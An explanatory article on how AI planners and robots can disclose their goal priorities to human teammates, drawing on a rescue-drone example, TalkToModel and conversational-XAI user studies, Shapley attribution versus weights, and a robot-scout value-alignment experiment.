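# How AI systems can explain their choices and priorities to human teammates when goals conflict

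## What teammates need to know when goals conflict

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that depend on one another to finish a task, such as pilots and their flight software or a rescue team and its drones. These teams regularly face goal conflicts, which arise when a team cannot meet all its goals or when its members rank them differently. If an AI system resolves the conflict, its human teammates need a way to find out what it gave up and why, and a way to object.

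In an invented example, a mountain rescue team is looking for a missing walker, and a planning program flies the team's only drone. A search of the first valley found nothing. The drone has enough charge left to search a second valley or to wait in reserve in case a ground party needs it, but not both. The planner holds it in reserve. The coordinator would have searched the second valley, and she wants to know why the drone is on the ground.

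The planner could report four different things to her. The first is its choice, which she can already see. The second is the estimates in its model, such as a one-in-ten chance that searching the second valley would find the walker. The third is what it can do, such as fly for twenty minutes, of which the search would use fifteen. The fourth is how it ranks the two goals, meaning how much of one it would give up to get more of the other.

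It is easy to mistake a report of one of these for a report of another, and a little arithmetic shows why that matters. Let $p$ be the planner's estimate of the chance that the search finds the walker, and $q$ its estimate of the chance that a ground party will need the drone later. Let $w_s$ and $w_r$ be the priority weights on searching and on the reserve, that is, numbers stating how much each goal counts in the decision. A very simple planner keeps the drone on the ground when

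$$w_r\,q > w_s\,p.$$

Suppose one planner uses equal weights, with $p = 0.1$ and $q = 0.2$. The drone stays. A second planner has $p = 0.3$ and $q = 0.2$ but counts the reserve double, so the drone stays again, by 0.4 to 0.3. The two planners look identical to the coordinator, but she would need a different argument for each. If she has just heard a whistle from the second valley, that news might raise $p$ by 0.15, which would reverse the first planner's choice (0.25 to 0.2) and also the second's (0.45 to 0.4). A fainter whistle worth 0.05 would reverse neither. Her main objection to the second planner is the doubling, which she can't dispute unless she knows about it. A feature attribution, which gives each input a share of the credit for the output, wouldn't necessarily help her, since in a model like this one the share mixes the estimate with the weight.

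Teammates also need to know what options the planner has on record, because a missing option may remove the conflict. For example, if the truck holds a charged spare battery that the planner has no record of, the goals don't conflict and nobody needs to discuss their ranking.

### Facts, plans and priorities

The coordinator and the planner can disagree about several things, and the right conversation depends on which. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the Autonomous Agents and Multi-Agent Systems (AAMAS) research community, count unstructured disagreement among the main weaknesses of current systems. The first step in their remedy is to identify the type of disagreement. People who are unsure of a fact need an inquiry, people with rival proposals need to deliberate, and people whose interests conflict may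 have to negotiate.

The vocabulary goes back to the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe. *Structuring Dialogue Between the People and Their Representatives*, a paper by Greenwood, Bench-Capon and McBurney about letters from citizens to politicians, sets out their types of dialogue by starting situation and aim. An inquiry starts from shared ignorance and aims at knowledge. Nobody on the rescue team knows whether the walker went into the second valley, so it is useful to check the phone records and ask the ground party what they heard, and a waste of time to argue about weights. Strictly, though, inquiry only fits if neither side has taken a position. If the planner's model represents the valley as empty and the coordinator is sure that it isn't, the exchange would count as persuasion in the paper's scheme, and each side should give the other evidence.

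Deliberation starts from a need to act and ends in a decision. The coordinator might accept the planner's odds and its ranking too, but propose a plan the planner never considered: flying only the lower half of the valley and landing at the road end, where a vehicle can collect the drone. The two would then have to compare plans against standards they already share.

In a negotiation, parties with different priorities exchange proposals until they agree on one or stop. Greenwood and colleagues describe it as an attempt to divide a resource when the competing claims on it can't all succeed, as with the battery. If the coordinator thinks the walker's chances should count for more than the ground party's cover, more facts about the valley may not change her mind. But she might accept a proposal to spend eight minutes over the most likely gully and then return with twelve minutes left. Each side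 would get less than it asked for. This is a trade-off, a gain on one goal in exchange for a loss on another, and the two sides can negotiate its size.

There is an oddity in applying this to a machine. Walton and Krabbe's negotiators each want the best deal for themselves, and a drone planner doesn't stand to gain anything. Its weight on the reserve came from somewhere else, perhaps a standing order from the incident commander or a default that a programmer typed in years ago. When the coordinator bargains with the planner she is really bargaining with those people, in their absence. This seems a good reason for the planner to report whose ranking it is applying as well as what the ranking is. Mirsky and colleagues make a related point about decisions that affect several users: folding everyone's position into a single recommendation can hide whose priorities won. They also stress that people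 may legitimately rank values differently, so a disagreement of this kind needn't mean that anyone has made a mistake. (A value, here, is what a person or machine treats as worth having, shown in what it will give up for it.)

People also misdiagnose disagreements in ordinary politics. Greenwood and colleagues give the example of a government that pays for lone parents' child care so that the parents can work. One minister might defend the policy because work is satisfying, another because wages lift families out of poverty, and a third because supporting every lone parent at home would cost too much. If the defence is loosely written, a critic may not be able to tell which of these reasons she is arguing against. Identifying the kind of disagreement only shows what would settle it, which could be proof of some fact, an argument about how to rank the values, or a new proposal that respects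 the other side's ranking.

Real conversations mix these types and shift between them, so a system that gave each exchange a single label at the start would often soon be wrong. Classifying them still helps designers tell when a conversation is over, which a fixed number of debate rounds doesn't. An inquiry can stop once the fact is established, and a negotiation stops when the parties reach a deal or someone gives up. The section below on formal argument dialogues covers how a machine might track the moves in such an exchange.

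### Where the demand came from

Researchers wanted machines that could explain their choices to human teammates long before machines could hold a conversation. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two basic properties of such systems. Observability means that users can see what an automated agent is doing and will do next. Directability means that users can redirect it fluently when they see a need to step in.

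Two years later Gary Klein, David Woods and three colleagues expanded the idea into a list of ten challenges for making automation a "team player". They started from joint activity among people, which they said rests on a mostly unspoken agreement to work together, including a willingness to relax one's own short-term goals for the sake of the team's. Several of the challenges follow from this agreement, including the requirement that agents make their status and intentions obvious. They had airline cockpits in mind, where pilots often wondered what the flight management software was doing and why.

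The seventh challenge is goal negotiation. When the situation changes and a team has to adapt, agents must convey both their current goals and the goals they might take up, so that the right people can join the discussion. Klein and his colleagues thought the planning software of the time was badly suited to this. It took in a set of goals and produced a plan, as though the goals were settled and the plan could cover everything. Such a program has no way to represent a goal as open to revision. The rescue planner has the same problem if its weights are in a configuration file that nobody on the mountain can read.

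They also doubted how far machines could go, and wrote that no automation in existence or on the horizon could enter fully into the sort of agreement that people make with each other. Language models have changed part of this, since an AI system can now talk about goals with ease, but Mirsky and colleagues say that fluent interaction alone doesn't establish shared understanding. Morey, Walli and colleagues (2023) look back on forty years of design guidance from this tradition and find no large-scale impact, which they attribute partly to a failure to translate its principles for the people who build the systems.

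The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) is the fullest official statement of what teammates need. In it, a US expert committee reviewed the research, focusing mainly on military teams. The committee wrote that effective teammates need aligned goals, but that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear." Teammates with different roles have different goals. Quandt's *'Human-AI Teaming'* (2023), a critical review of the report, gives the example of soldiers who must secure a position but can't succeed until pilots destroy a target. When the enemy turns out to have already abandoned the target, both groups' aims change at once.

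Earlier theory offers limited help with this. According to Gal and Grosz (2022), AI models of collaboration treat an overarching goal shared by all participants as a defining feature. The coordinator and the planner share the goal of getting people off the mountain alive, but that goal doesn't determine how they should use the battery.

The committee was more definite about what a machine should show. It defined transparency as the understandability and predictability of a system, and divided it into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives people a real-time picture of what the system is doing, while explainability gives them the reasons for an action or recommendation afterward. The committee expected that under time pressure people would decide mostly from the display, and that explanations would mainly improve their mental models (what a person believes about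 how a machine decides and what it will do next) for later decisions. If that is right, the coordinator needs the ranking on her screen before the drone lands, because even a good explanation at the debriefing would come too late to help this walker.

There is some experimental support for showing people more information about an agent's decisions. The National Academies committee cites a study by Mercado and colleagues in which adding an agent's reasoning to the display raised people's correct use of the agent by 11% and their correct rejection of it by 12%. Adding its uncertainty as well brought further increases of 2% and 14%, respectively. These results are encouraging, particularly for rejection, but the study separated only reasoning from uncertainty and didn't isolate the effect of stating priorities. The committee also complained that transparency studies vary widely in what they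 display. Most of the frameworks it reviewed call for a system to show its purpose or goals, but a planner can show that it has two goals without showing which one it will sacrifice when they conflict.

### Who decides

People can negotiate with an AI system without giving it a vote. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, the second chapter of the National Academies' report, notes general agreement in the field that a human should be in charge of the team, because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and perform better when they stay engaged. The chapter rejects the idea that calling an AI system a teammate gives it equal authority. Human teammates often have unequal authority too. A flight crew's navigator, for example, can say that a route is bad even though someone else is in command.

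The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate". He thinks it will mislead users about what they are getting, and prefers terms like "supertools" or "active appliances" that make clear that the machine serves people's goals. The committee granted that his arguments have merit but kept the word, reasoning that interdependence is what makes a team. Dogs and drones worked alongside people after the 2021 Surfside condominium collapse in Florida, and nobody needed to think of them as equals. The label makes little difference here, because on either view the planner can propose keeping the reserve, object when the coordinator overrules it, and tell her the consequences of her choice, but the decision is hers.

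A system's authority can also vary by task. Designers call the amount of control a system has over a task its level of automation, and the National Academies committee points out that this level can differ between tasks and change over time. Sometimes people do give the system the final decision. The US Air Force fits fighters with software that takes the controls when a crash into the ground is imminent. The committee reports that the software has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent. People set its priorities beforehand, for one narrow emergency in which there is no time for discussion.

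The rescue scene allows more time than that, but not unlimited time, and a coordinator may have a formal right to decide without being able to use it meaningfully. The National Academies committee summarises a NATO working group's conclusion that meaningful control requires freedom of choice, the power to affect the system, enough time to do so, an adequate understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A coordinator who has thirty seconds to answer a request for approval and no idea what the reserve is for has, at most, freedom of choice and the power to affect the system. Asking her about everything would not solve this, because repeated requests for approval become a burden of their own, as Mirsky and colleagues observe. If her radio is dead, the planner's default action decides the matter. That default is therefore also a ranking of the goals, and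 she should know what it is before the drone takes off.

### Four questions for every case

The systems in the following sections range from chat windows to robot scouts, and their builders measured very different things. We can still compare them by asking the same four questions about each system.

1. Does the system disclose its priorities? A report of its choice, its estimates or its battery level doesn't count. The disclosure has to put the ranking in a form that a teammate could dispute, as "the reserve counts double" does. A contrastive explanation, which answers "why this rather than that?" by comparing the choice with a named alternative, may get there or may stop at the facts.

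2. Is the disclosure faithful? A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the decision, whether or not it sounds convincing. Mirsky and colleagues warn that a fluent rationale can win acceptance without identifying the real basis of a recommendation, and that the reasoning which language models write out can omit factors that influenced the answer. In the rescue scene one could change the weights, watch the drone's behaviour change, and see whether the explanation changes with it.

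3. Can a person change the priorities? The means are often simple, and the National Academies committee describes slider bars for adjusting an algorithm's weights as fairly common. The harder part is settling what a correction covers. When the coordinator orders the drone into the valley, she might be overruling one flight, or telling the planner that it has misjudged what the team wants on every search. A system that can't tell these apart may ignore her next time, or obey her too broadly.

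4. Did anyone test it with people? Simulated partners can turn up failures cheaply, but Mirsky and colleagues hold that they can't stand in for human evidence about learning, trust or autonomy. It also matters who the people were and how much time they had. The National Academies committee doubted that measures of explainability from research settings would carry over to the field, since a computer scientist who queries a model afterwards is in a very different position from a team member with a life-and-death decision to make and little time to make it.

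## Chat interfaces to standard explanation methods

The coordinator on the mountain would most naturally ask her question in plain words, and people can already do that with some machine learning models. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) describes a chat program that answers typed questions about any classifier trained on a table of data. A classifier sorts cases into categories, such as patients who probably do or don't have diabetes. TalkToModel answers each question using existing explanation methods, which analysts otherwise run by writing code or clicking through a dashboard, so users can learn only what those methods can show.

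### From a typed question to an answer

Suppose a nurse asks TalkToModel, a chat interface to a classifier, what the diabetes model predicts for patients over 30, and what would happen if their body mass index (BMI) rose by ten. A language model translates her question into a short program in a query language with 24 operations. The program selects the patients over 30, gets their predictions, adds ten to each BMI and gets the predictions again. TalkToModel runs the program on the classifier and puts the results into a prewritten sentence. In the paper's example, the share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. If the nurse then asks which inputs matter most "for these people", another operation looks up the last group she selected.

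Slack and colleagues used prewritten sentences so that the system couldn't make up results. Translating users' questions into programs was less reliable. Their best translator produced exactly the right program for 76.8% of test questions about the diabetes data and 63.5% about a credit data set. On questions whose structure wasn't in its training data, the figures fell to 51.2% and 44.6%. A user may therefore get a correct answer to a question she didn't ask, though the reply restates the group and the change it applies to, so she has a chance to notice the mistake.

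TalkToModel answers "why" questions with feature attribution. It computes several attributions for the same prediction and keeps the most faithful one. To compare them, it adds random noise to the inputs that each attribution ranks highest and measures how much the prediction changes. This tests faithfulness because the result depends on the classifier's behaviour, but it only selects the best candidate, which might still be poor.

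### Tests with people

The original user study compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard. Slack and colleagues recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no machine learning experience, and 13 machine learning professionals. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool, in random order. The healthcare workers got 91.8% of the questions they completed right with the chat and 66.1% with the dashboard. The professionals got 100% and 62.5%. The median time per question was 76.3 seconds with the chat and 158.8 seconds with the dashboard.

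These differences are large, but the questions tested whether people could find a fact about the model, such as whether glucose mattered more than age for a certain patient. Nobody in the study had to decide whether to accept a prediction. Nearly half of the healthcare workers' mistakes with the dashboard came from two questions that took several clicks to answer, both about the top inputs for one person.

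In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, a study of explainable AI (XAI), He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 participants to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. One group saw only the advice. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chats, or a free-form chat that ran on GPT-4. Final accuracy was between 62% and 67% in every group and did not differ significantly. But people who could explore explanations were less likely to keep a correct first answer when the model was wrong. Those who saw only the advice kept it 57% of the time on average, compared with 29% for the dashboard, 23% and 26% for the scripted chats, and 11% for the GPT-4 chat.

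The GPT-4 group also scored worst at identifying which inputs the model relied on. The paper's abstract says that chat improved understanding more than the dashboard did, but the paper's hypothesis test did not support this. The people given the most fluent explanations made the fewest justified objections, which is worrying for a team with conflicting goals because an explanation should help the coordinator object when she has good reason to.

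The newest comparison, *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, 2026), is much smaller. It tested a chat and a dashboard that used the same heart disease classifier and explanation methods. In the chat, a current language model chose which functions to run but never saw their output, which went straight to the user. Only five participants gave usable answers, so the results are anecdotal. When asked for the main factor in one patient's prediction, four of the five answered correctly with the chat, while all five named the model's top factor overall with the dashboard. The three participants who gave interviews wanted the chat and dashboard combined in one tool.

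When asked to describe the model, one participant described the chat's language model instead of the heart classifier. This mistake is easy to make when a program uses the first person. It would be serious in a conversation about priorities, because the language model has no part in the decision.

### Why credit isn't priority

A common form of feature attribution uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. The simplest case is a linear score, which multiplies each input $x_j$ by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. If the inputs are statistically independent, *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) proves that the credit for input $j$ is

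$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j),$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the input's average. Credit is the weight times the distance from the average.

A hypothetical planner scores options with a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on safety. It picks an option that is 0.1 above average on speed and 0.5 above average on safety. The credits are $0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.06$ for speed and $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$ for safety. A teammate who reads these credits as priorities will conclude that the planner puts safety first, although it gives speed the larger weight. She might then see no reason to object, even if she wanted more caution.

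A planner with the opposite ranking can produce the same credits:

| Planner | Input | Weight | Distance above average | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts speed first | Speed | 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| | Safety | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Puts safety first | Speed | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| | Safety | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

An input at its average value gets no Shapley credit, however large its weight. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives an example in which a person's height and body weight both receive zero because both are average. *Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (2023) proposes calling the weight "importance" and the Shapley credit "influence". In its example, a university course's weight is the number of study credits it carries, which stays the same whatever mark a student gets.

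Someone who knew the averages could divide by them to recover the weights, since $0.20 / 0.5 = 0.4$. But this only works for a linear score. The diabetes model in the TalkToModel study combined many decision trees, so it had no single weight for each input.

The answer to "which matters more?" can also depend on which explanation method the software selects. One of TalkToModel's candidates is LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one case and returns its coefficients. These are closer to weights than to credits, so in the example LIME would probably rank speed first, while the Shapley method ranks safety first. TalkToModel's noise test would favour LIME's ranking here, because adding equal noise to each input changes the score more for the input with the larger weight. The paper's sample replies omit the method's name.

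So attribution doesn't reveal priorities, even in the simplest model. The diabetes model relies on glucose because glucose helps to predict diabetes, which isn't a value judgement. A classifier's priorities are more likely to be found in the balance between kinds of error. In its test, the heart disease classifier of Barbu and colleagues missed a quarter of the patients who had the disease and wrongly flagged 16% of those who didn't. Flagging more people would catch more disease but also cause more false alarms, and doctors could reasonably disagree about that trade-off. A chat can report the error rates, but users can't tell from them whether anyone weighed one kind of mistake against the other.

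### What would flip the answer

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different output. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the model would have approved her if her income had been somewhat higher. TalkToModel finds these changes with a search method called DiCE, which gives the user several different ones.

Counterfactuals can get closer to a ranking than attributions do. Suppose the speed-first planner accepts only options that score more than 0.20 above average. Its chosen option scores 0.26 above, so the planner would reject it if it were 0.1 slower or 0.15 less safe. The planner therefore treats 0.1 of speed as worth 0.15 of safety. A teammate who thought to ask for both figures could work this out. In a more complicated model, this trade-off might hold only near that one option.

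Still, the exchange rate is only what the planner happens to apply. A counterfactual tells the loan applicant how to pass the lender's test, and gives her no help with whether income should count for so much in it. The same goes for the teammate who thinks that safety is worth more than speed. (Contrastive explanations of whole plans, which come up below with a robot planner, go further by stating what each plan gives up.)

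### Reading in more than is there

People often don't notice these limits. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people without machine learning training about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Participants mostly read each explanation correctly, but when asked about something it didn't show, they tended to invent a rule to answer. Seven assumed that the inputs in the smallest counterfactual change were the most important. Four took an input's negative credit as a sign of which way to change that input. More explanations, in a dashboard or a chat, didn't reliably correct these mistakes, and some participants took the extra material as confirmation.

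Xuan and colleagues then built a chat, also called Explanation Navigator, that checks each question against the explanation on the screen. If the explanation can't answer it, the chat tells the user why and shows one that can. They tested it on 316 people, who practised with the chat and then answered questions without it. Some questions had no answer in the explanation, so the correct response was "cannot tell". For attributions, people who had seen only the explanation recognised 28.7% of these. This rose to 49.7% with a version of the chat that pointed out the limit without offering an alternative, and to 65.7% with the full version. For charts that show how the prediction changes as one input varies, the figures were 16.4%, 34.3% and 60.6%.

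After the chat, accuracy also rose on the answerable questions, from 67.6% to 80.4% for attributions. This suggests that people had learned something about what the explanation meant, and were not just answering "cannot tell" more often.

The study didn't include questions about priorities, which would be a harder test. The full version works by directing people to an explanation that contains the answer. If none of the system's methods shows how goals are ranked, the full version can only acknowledge that limit, as the weaker version did.

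### Explanations people want and can use

Slack and colleagues found that TalkToModel's query language could express 30 of the 31 questions in a published list of questions people ask about AI systems. The list left out questions about the people around the model, such as how others had fared with it, which the researchers considered beyond the system's scope.

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, showed nine doctors and five teachers a mock-up of an AI recommendation tool, asked what they would do with it, and sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information and 60 actions. Participants wanted some technical information, but they also wanted to know what the tool's makers had assumed about their work, why colleagues had accepted or rejected a recommendation, and what the recommendation would mean for patients or parents. They also wanted a way to report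 problems and to know how soon someone would respond. One teacher said she would lose faith in the tool if a correction took a semester. Because the mock-up didn't work, the interviews are better evidence of what people want than of what they would use.

An explanation that leads to no action can still feel useful. In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, a position paper without new data, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that people look for information when they expect it to help them act, feel better or understand more, and that they often misjudge all three. They describe a user who keeps asking a forecasting system why it predicts a bad outcome, as though understanding the forecast would let him prevent it. A chat about fixed priorities could create the same illusion of control. The coordinator might spend ten minutes questioning the planner and come away feeling that she had taken part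 in the decision.

### Questions with and without an answer

Through a chat interface like TalkToModel, a user can learn what a model predicts for a person or group, which inputs drove the prediction, what change would flip it, and how often and for whom the model is wrong. This would help the coordinator find and correct a mistaken estimate, for example if the planner had based its odds for the second valley on an old weather report.

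None of the 24 operations directly answers "What would you give up for this?", because none reports an exchange rate between goals. She could try to work one out by changing inputs and watching the output, but she would have to know that she was looking for an exchange rate. If she asked the question in the chat, she might get a confident answer to a different one. Barbu and colleagues tested six recent language models on 25 requests that their system couldn't support, and the models responded correctly to between 64% and 92% of them. Some models treated questions about treatment or prognosis as requests for data and ran the explanation functions anyway. A model could similarly respond to a question about sacrifice by returning a list of credits with safety at the top.

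TalkToModel can't answer "Will you change it?" either. Its "change" operation alters the patient's data and leaves the model as it was. The nurse can ask what would happen if a patient's BMI were lower, but she has no way to reduce the weight the model gives BMI.

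## Robot scouts that report their estimate of the commander's priorities

*In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of simulated robots whose priority weights are their estimate of what their human commander wants. Unlike the classifier behind TalkToModel, the robots change their weights during the job. They tell the commander their estimate as they go, and she corrects it by accepting or rejecting their plans.

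### One round of the game

The Scout Exploration Game runs in a web browser. A human commander and three robot scouts have to find a safe path across a 20-by-20-tile map, from a base in the bottom right corner to a destination in the top left. The scouts reveal the contents of tiles as they get close to them. The team has four goals: to save time, investigate devices that may be bombs, explore the map and collect resources. These goals conflict because a detour to a gold brick or a suspicious circuit takes time.

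Yuan and colleagues expressed the commander's priorities as four percentages, one for each goal, that add up to 100. They randomly assigned each commander one of seven sets of percentages and showed it only to her. Four sets had one dominant goal, two had a pair of equally important goals, and one had some weight on every goal except resources. The commander can't steer the scouts or look at the terrain herself, so she depends on them for the map. The scouts have to learn from her how much each goal matters.

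This arrangement comes from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework in which a person and a robot share one objective but only the person knows what it is. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argued that the person acts partly as a teacher and that the robot should interpret her actions accordingly. A good teacher needs to know what the pupil has got wrong, but *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) points out that people may struggle to keep track of a robot's estimate of the objective, which is a good reason for the robot to report it.

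In each round, the scouts first work out the best joint plan under their current estimate of the commander's priorities. Each scout then proposes its part of the plan, with or without an explanation depending on the version of the game. The commander accepts or rejects each of the three proposals, so she has eight possible answers. The scouts update their estimate from her answer and move. If she accepted a scout's proposal, the scout follows it as far as the terrain allows. If she rejected it, the scout makes a new plan from the updated estimate and carries it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one set of proposals per round because otherwise a commander could keep rejecting plans until she got the one she wanted, in effect driving the robots by remote control.

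The scouts always propose the plan that seems best under their current estimate of the commander's priorities, which lets her see mistakes in the estimate. If she cares about bombs and all three scouts propose to walk past the suspicious devices, she can tell that something is wrong with their estimate. The scouts could learn faster by proposing the plans most informative about her priorities, but they tend to be least sure of those plans, and the researchers expected that proposing them would make the scouts look unreliable.

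### Learning from a yes or a no

Let $\theta$ be the scouts' estimate of the four weights, which starts at 0.25 for each goal. For proposal $i$, let $f_i^{+}$ list what the team expects to achieve on the four goals if its plan includes the proposal, and $f_i^{-}$ what it expects if the plan leaves it out. The scouts predict that the commander will accept with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\beta_1\,\theta\cdot f_i^{+}}}{e^{\beta_1\,\theta\cdot f_i^{+}} + e^{\beta_1\,\theta\cdot f_i^{-}}}.$$

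The constant $\beta_1$ sets how reliably the commander is expected to pick the better option. The more a proposal helps with the goals she seems to care about, the more likely she is to accept it.

Once she answers, the scouts shift the weights in the direction that makes her answer more probable. Write $m_i = 1$ if she accepts proposal $i$ and $m_i = 0$ if she rejects it, and let $d_i = f_i^{+} - f_i^{-}$ be the difference the proposal makes. The direction then simplifies to

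$$g(m) = \beta_1 \sum_i (m_i - p_i)\,d_i.$$

An answer that the scouts confidently predicted hardly moves the weights, and a surprising answer moves them a lot.

In a made-up case, a single proposal gains 0.4 on time, loses 0.4 on bombs and makes no difference to the other goals. Under equal weights the gain and the loss cancel out, so $p = 0.5$. The commander rejects the proposal. With $\beta_1 = 1$, the direction is $-0.2$ for time and $+0.2$ for bombs. With a learning rate $\eta$ of 0.5, the weight on time drops from 0.25 to 0.15 and the weight on bombs rises from 0.25 to 0.35.

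So far the scouts have used only what the answer literally shows, which is that she preferred to do without this plan. They also use the fact that she chose this answer over the others. If somebody calls her coffee warm, we conclude that it isn't hot, because she would have said so. In the same way, a commander who knows that the scouts are learning from her will tend to choose the answer that corrects them best. Yuan and colleagues express this as

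$$q(m) \propto e^{-\beta_2\,\lVert \theta + \eta\, g(m) - \theta^{*} \rVert^2},$$

where $\theta^{*}$ stands for her true weights and $\beta_2$ for how strongly she favours instructive answers. The expression between the bars is the error that would remain in the estimate after answer $m$. The smaller the error, the more likely she is to give that answer. Putting both parts together gives the full update:

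$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\Big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[g(m')\big]\Big).$$

The last term compares the shift from her actual answer with the average shift over all the answers she could have given. The scouts don't have $\theta^{*}$, so they substitute their estimate from the literal part. Finally, they adjust the weights, if necessary, to keep them positive and adding up to 1. In the example, with $\beta_2 = 1$, the extra term moves almost another 0.1 from time to bombs, leaving time at about 0.05 and bombs at about 0.45. This term can only enlarge the step when there is a single proposal, but with three proposals it can also change how the step is divided among the goals.

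The idea of learning from a teacher's choices comes from *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021), which proved that, under mild assumptions, a learner that takes its teacher's intentions into account does better than one that doesn't. This works less well when the commander isn't trying to teach. If she rejects a plan out of impatience, the scouts will still treat her answer as a carefully chosen lesson. The experiment doesn't show how much this part of the rule contributed, because every group played with scouts that used it.

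The rule also treats every rejection as evidence about priorities. That is reasonable in the game, where the commander knows nothing about the terrain that the scouts don't also know. It would be a mistake on the mountain. If the coordinator overruled the planner because she had heard a whistle from the second valley, the planner would only need a better estimate of the odds for that valley. The rule would instead raise the weight on searching and keep it raised for later decisions.

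### How the scouts choose an explanation

Each explanation combines content from the planner with a sentence template. The content includes what the scouts have observed and their current estimate of the weights. The templates differ in features such as whether they name a target or compare the plan with an alternative. After every round, the commander rates how satisfied she is with the proposals and explanations. A statistical model uses her ratings to track which kinds of explanation she finds useful at that stage of the game, and the program picks a template to match. It also has shortened templates for things the scouts have already told her.

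Yuan and colleagues compared three versions of the game. In the simplest, a scout only announced its proposed path. A brief explanation added the main benefit, such as the path being in the top 1% for saving time. A full explanation also included the drawbacks. A scout might report that it wanted to "save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection", and the commander could see how the estimated weights were changing.

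The full version comes close to what the mountain coordinator needed, because it names the goals that a plan sacrifices. It should also report the weights faithfully, since the planner and the explanation use the same estimate. Choosing the template by how satisfied people are with it seems riskier. People may prefer an explanation that reassures them to one that helps them catch a mistake, and in the loan study by He and colleagues, people raised the fewest justified objections when the explanations were most fluent.

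### What the scouts and the commanders learned

To measure how well the scouts had understood their commander, Yuan and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$. It takes every pair of goals and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four goals make six pairs. If the scouts put only one pair in the wrong order, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. Identical rankings score 1, reversed rankings score −1, and a random order averages 0.

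The analysis covered 135 students, 45 for each version of the game. The share of pairs in the table is calculated from $\tau$ and ignores ties.

| Version | Scouts' estimate compared with the true weights ($\tau$) | Pairs in the right order | Commanders' reading of the scouts | Average playing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals only | 0.2 | 60% | Did not improve during the game | 20.8 minutes |
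| Brief explanations | 0.4 | 70% | Improved, and beat proposals only by the end | 22.5 minutes |
| Full explanations | 0.5 | 75% | Best of the three from halfway on | 32.3 minutes |

Guessing would get half the pairs right, so the scouts that gave no explanations learned rather little. The scouts used the same learning rule in all three versions, so the improvement must have come from the commanders, who apparently gave more helpful answers when they knew what a proposal was for. The advantage of explaining appeared within the first quarter of the game and lasted to the end. The difference between brief and full explanations was not significant.

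Ties in some of the true rankings may have lowered these scores. A tied pair counts neither for nor against an estimate, so with one tie and no correction for it, an estimate that puts everything else in order scores only 0.83. More importantly, $\tau$ measures only the order of the goals, so an estimate could score perfectly despite a serious disagreement about how much of one goal to give up for another. Weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent rank the goals in the same way as weights of 85, 8, 5 and 2 percent, but a team using the second set would ignore almost everything except its first goal.

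Every second round, the commanders also set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts' current weights were. Full explanations helped most with this task, but the commanders' better understanding didn't clearly make them better teachers. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the extra detail may have overloaded people who already had a map and three scouts to follow, or that the eight possible answers may have been too coarse for commanders to make use of it. The second suggestion seems convincing. A commander who realised that the scouts overrated resources by ten points couldn't tell them, because the scouts never received the estimates she entered on the sliders.

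An obvious comparison would have been a version in which the commander could drag those sliders to the right values. The researchers made the scouts infer the weights because, they argue, people's needs vary too much to program in advance, and people and machines may represent those needs differently. That fairly describes much real work, but it is less true of the game, where the commander had the exact percentages on her screen.

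Trust didn't differ significantly between the versions. The scouts always reached the destination in the end, so participants had little reason to distrust them. The experiment also doesn't show whether better-informed scouts completed better missions, a question Yuan and colleagues left for future work. Of the 148 people who passed the attention checks, the researchers removed 13 whose alignment scores were outliers. Excluding people because of the outcome under study can make groups look more different than they are, although the main differences here were large.

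Full explanations took an extra ten minutes, which mattered little because the game doesn't advance until the player acts (the section on AI teammates that explain themselves covers faster joint work). The scouts reported their estimate of the commander's priorities, but she couldn't ask them questions, such as what they would do if time mattered less or why they had not gone round by the north. Yuan and colleagues list such "what if" questions as a possible addition.

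### Guessing the estimate from the robot's actions

In some theoretical work, the robot gives no explanations, and the person infers its estimate of her priorities from its behaviour. Earlier models of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning often assumed that the person knows this estimate. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, Proceedings of the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2026) replaces this assumption with a model of how she might work it out. The algorithm keeps 100 guesses about the robot's current estimate. Each time the robot acts, the algorithm gives more weight to the guesses that would have predicted the action, then copies those with high weights and drops those with low weights. This technique is called particle filtering. The simulated person uses the result to choose actions that will teach the robot what it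 is missing.

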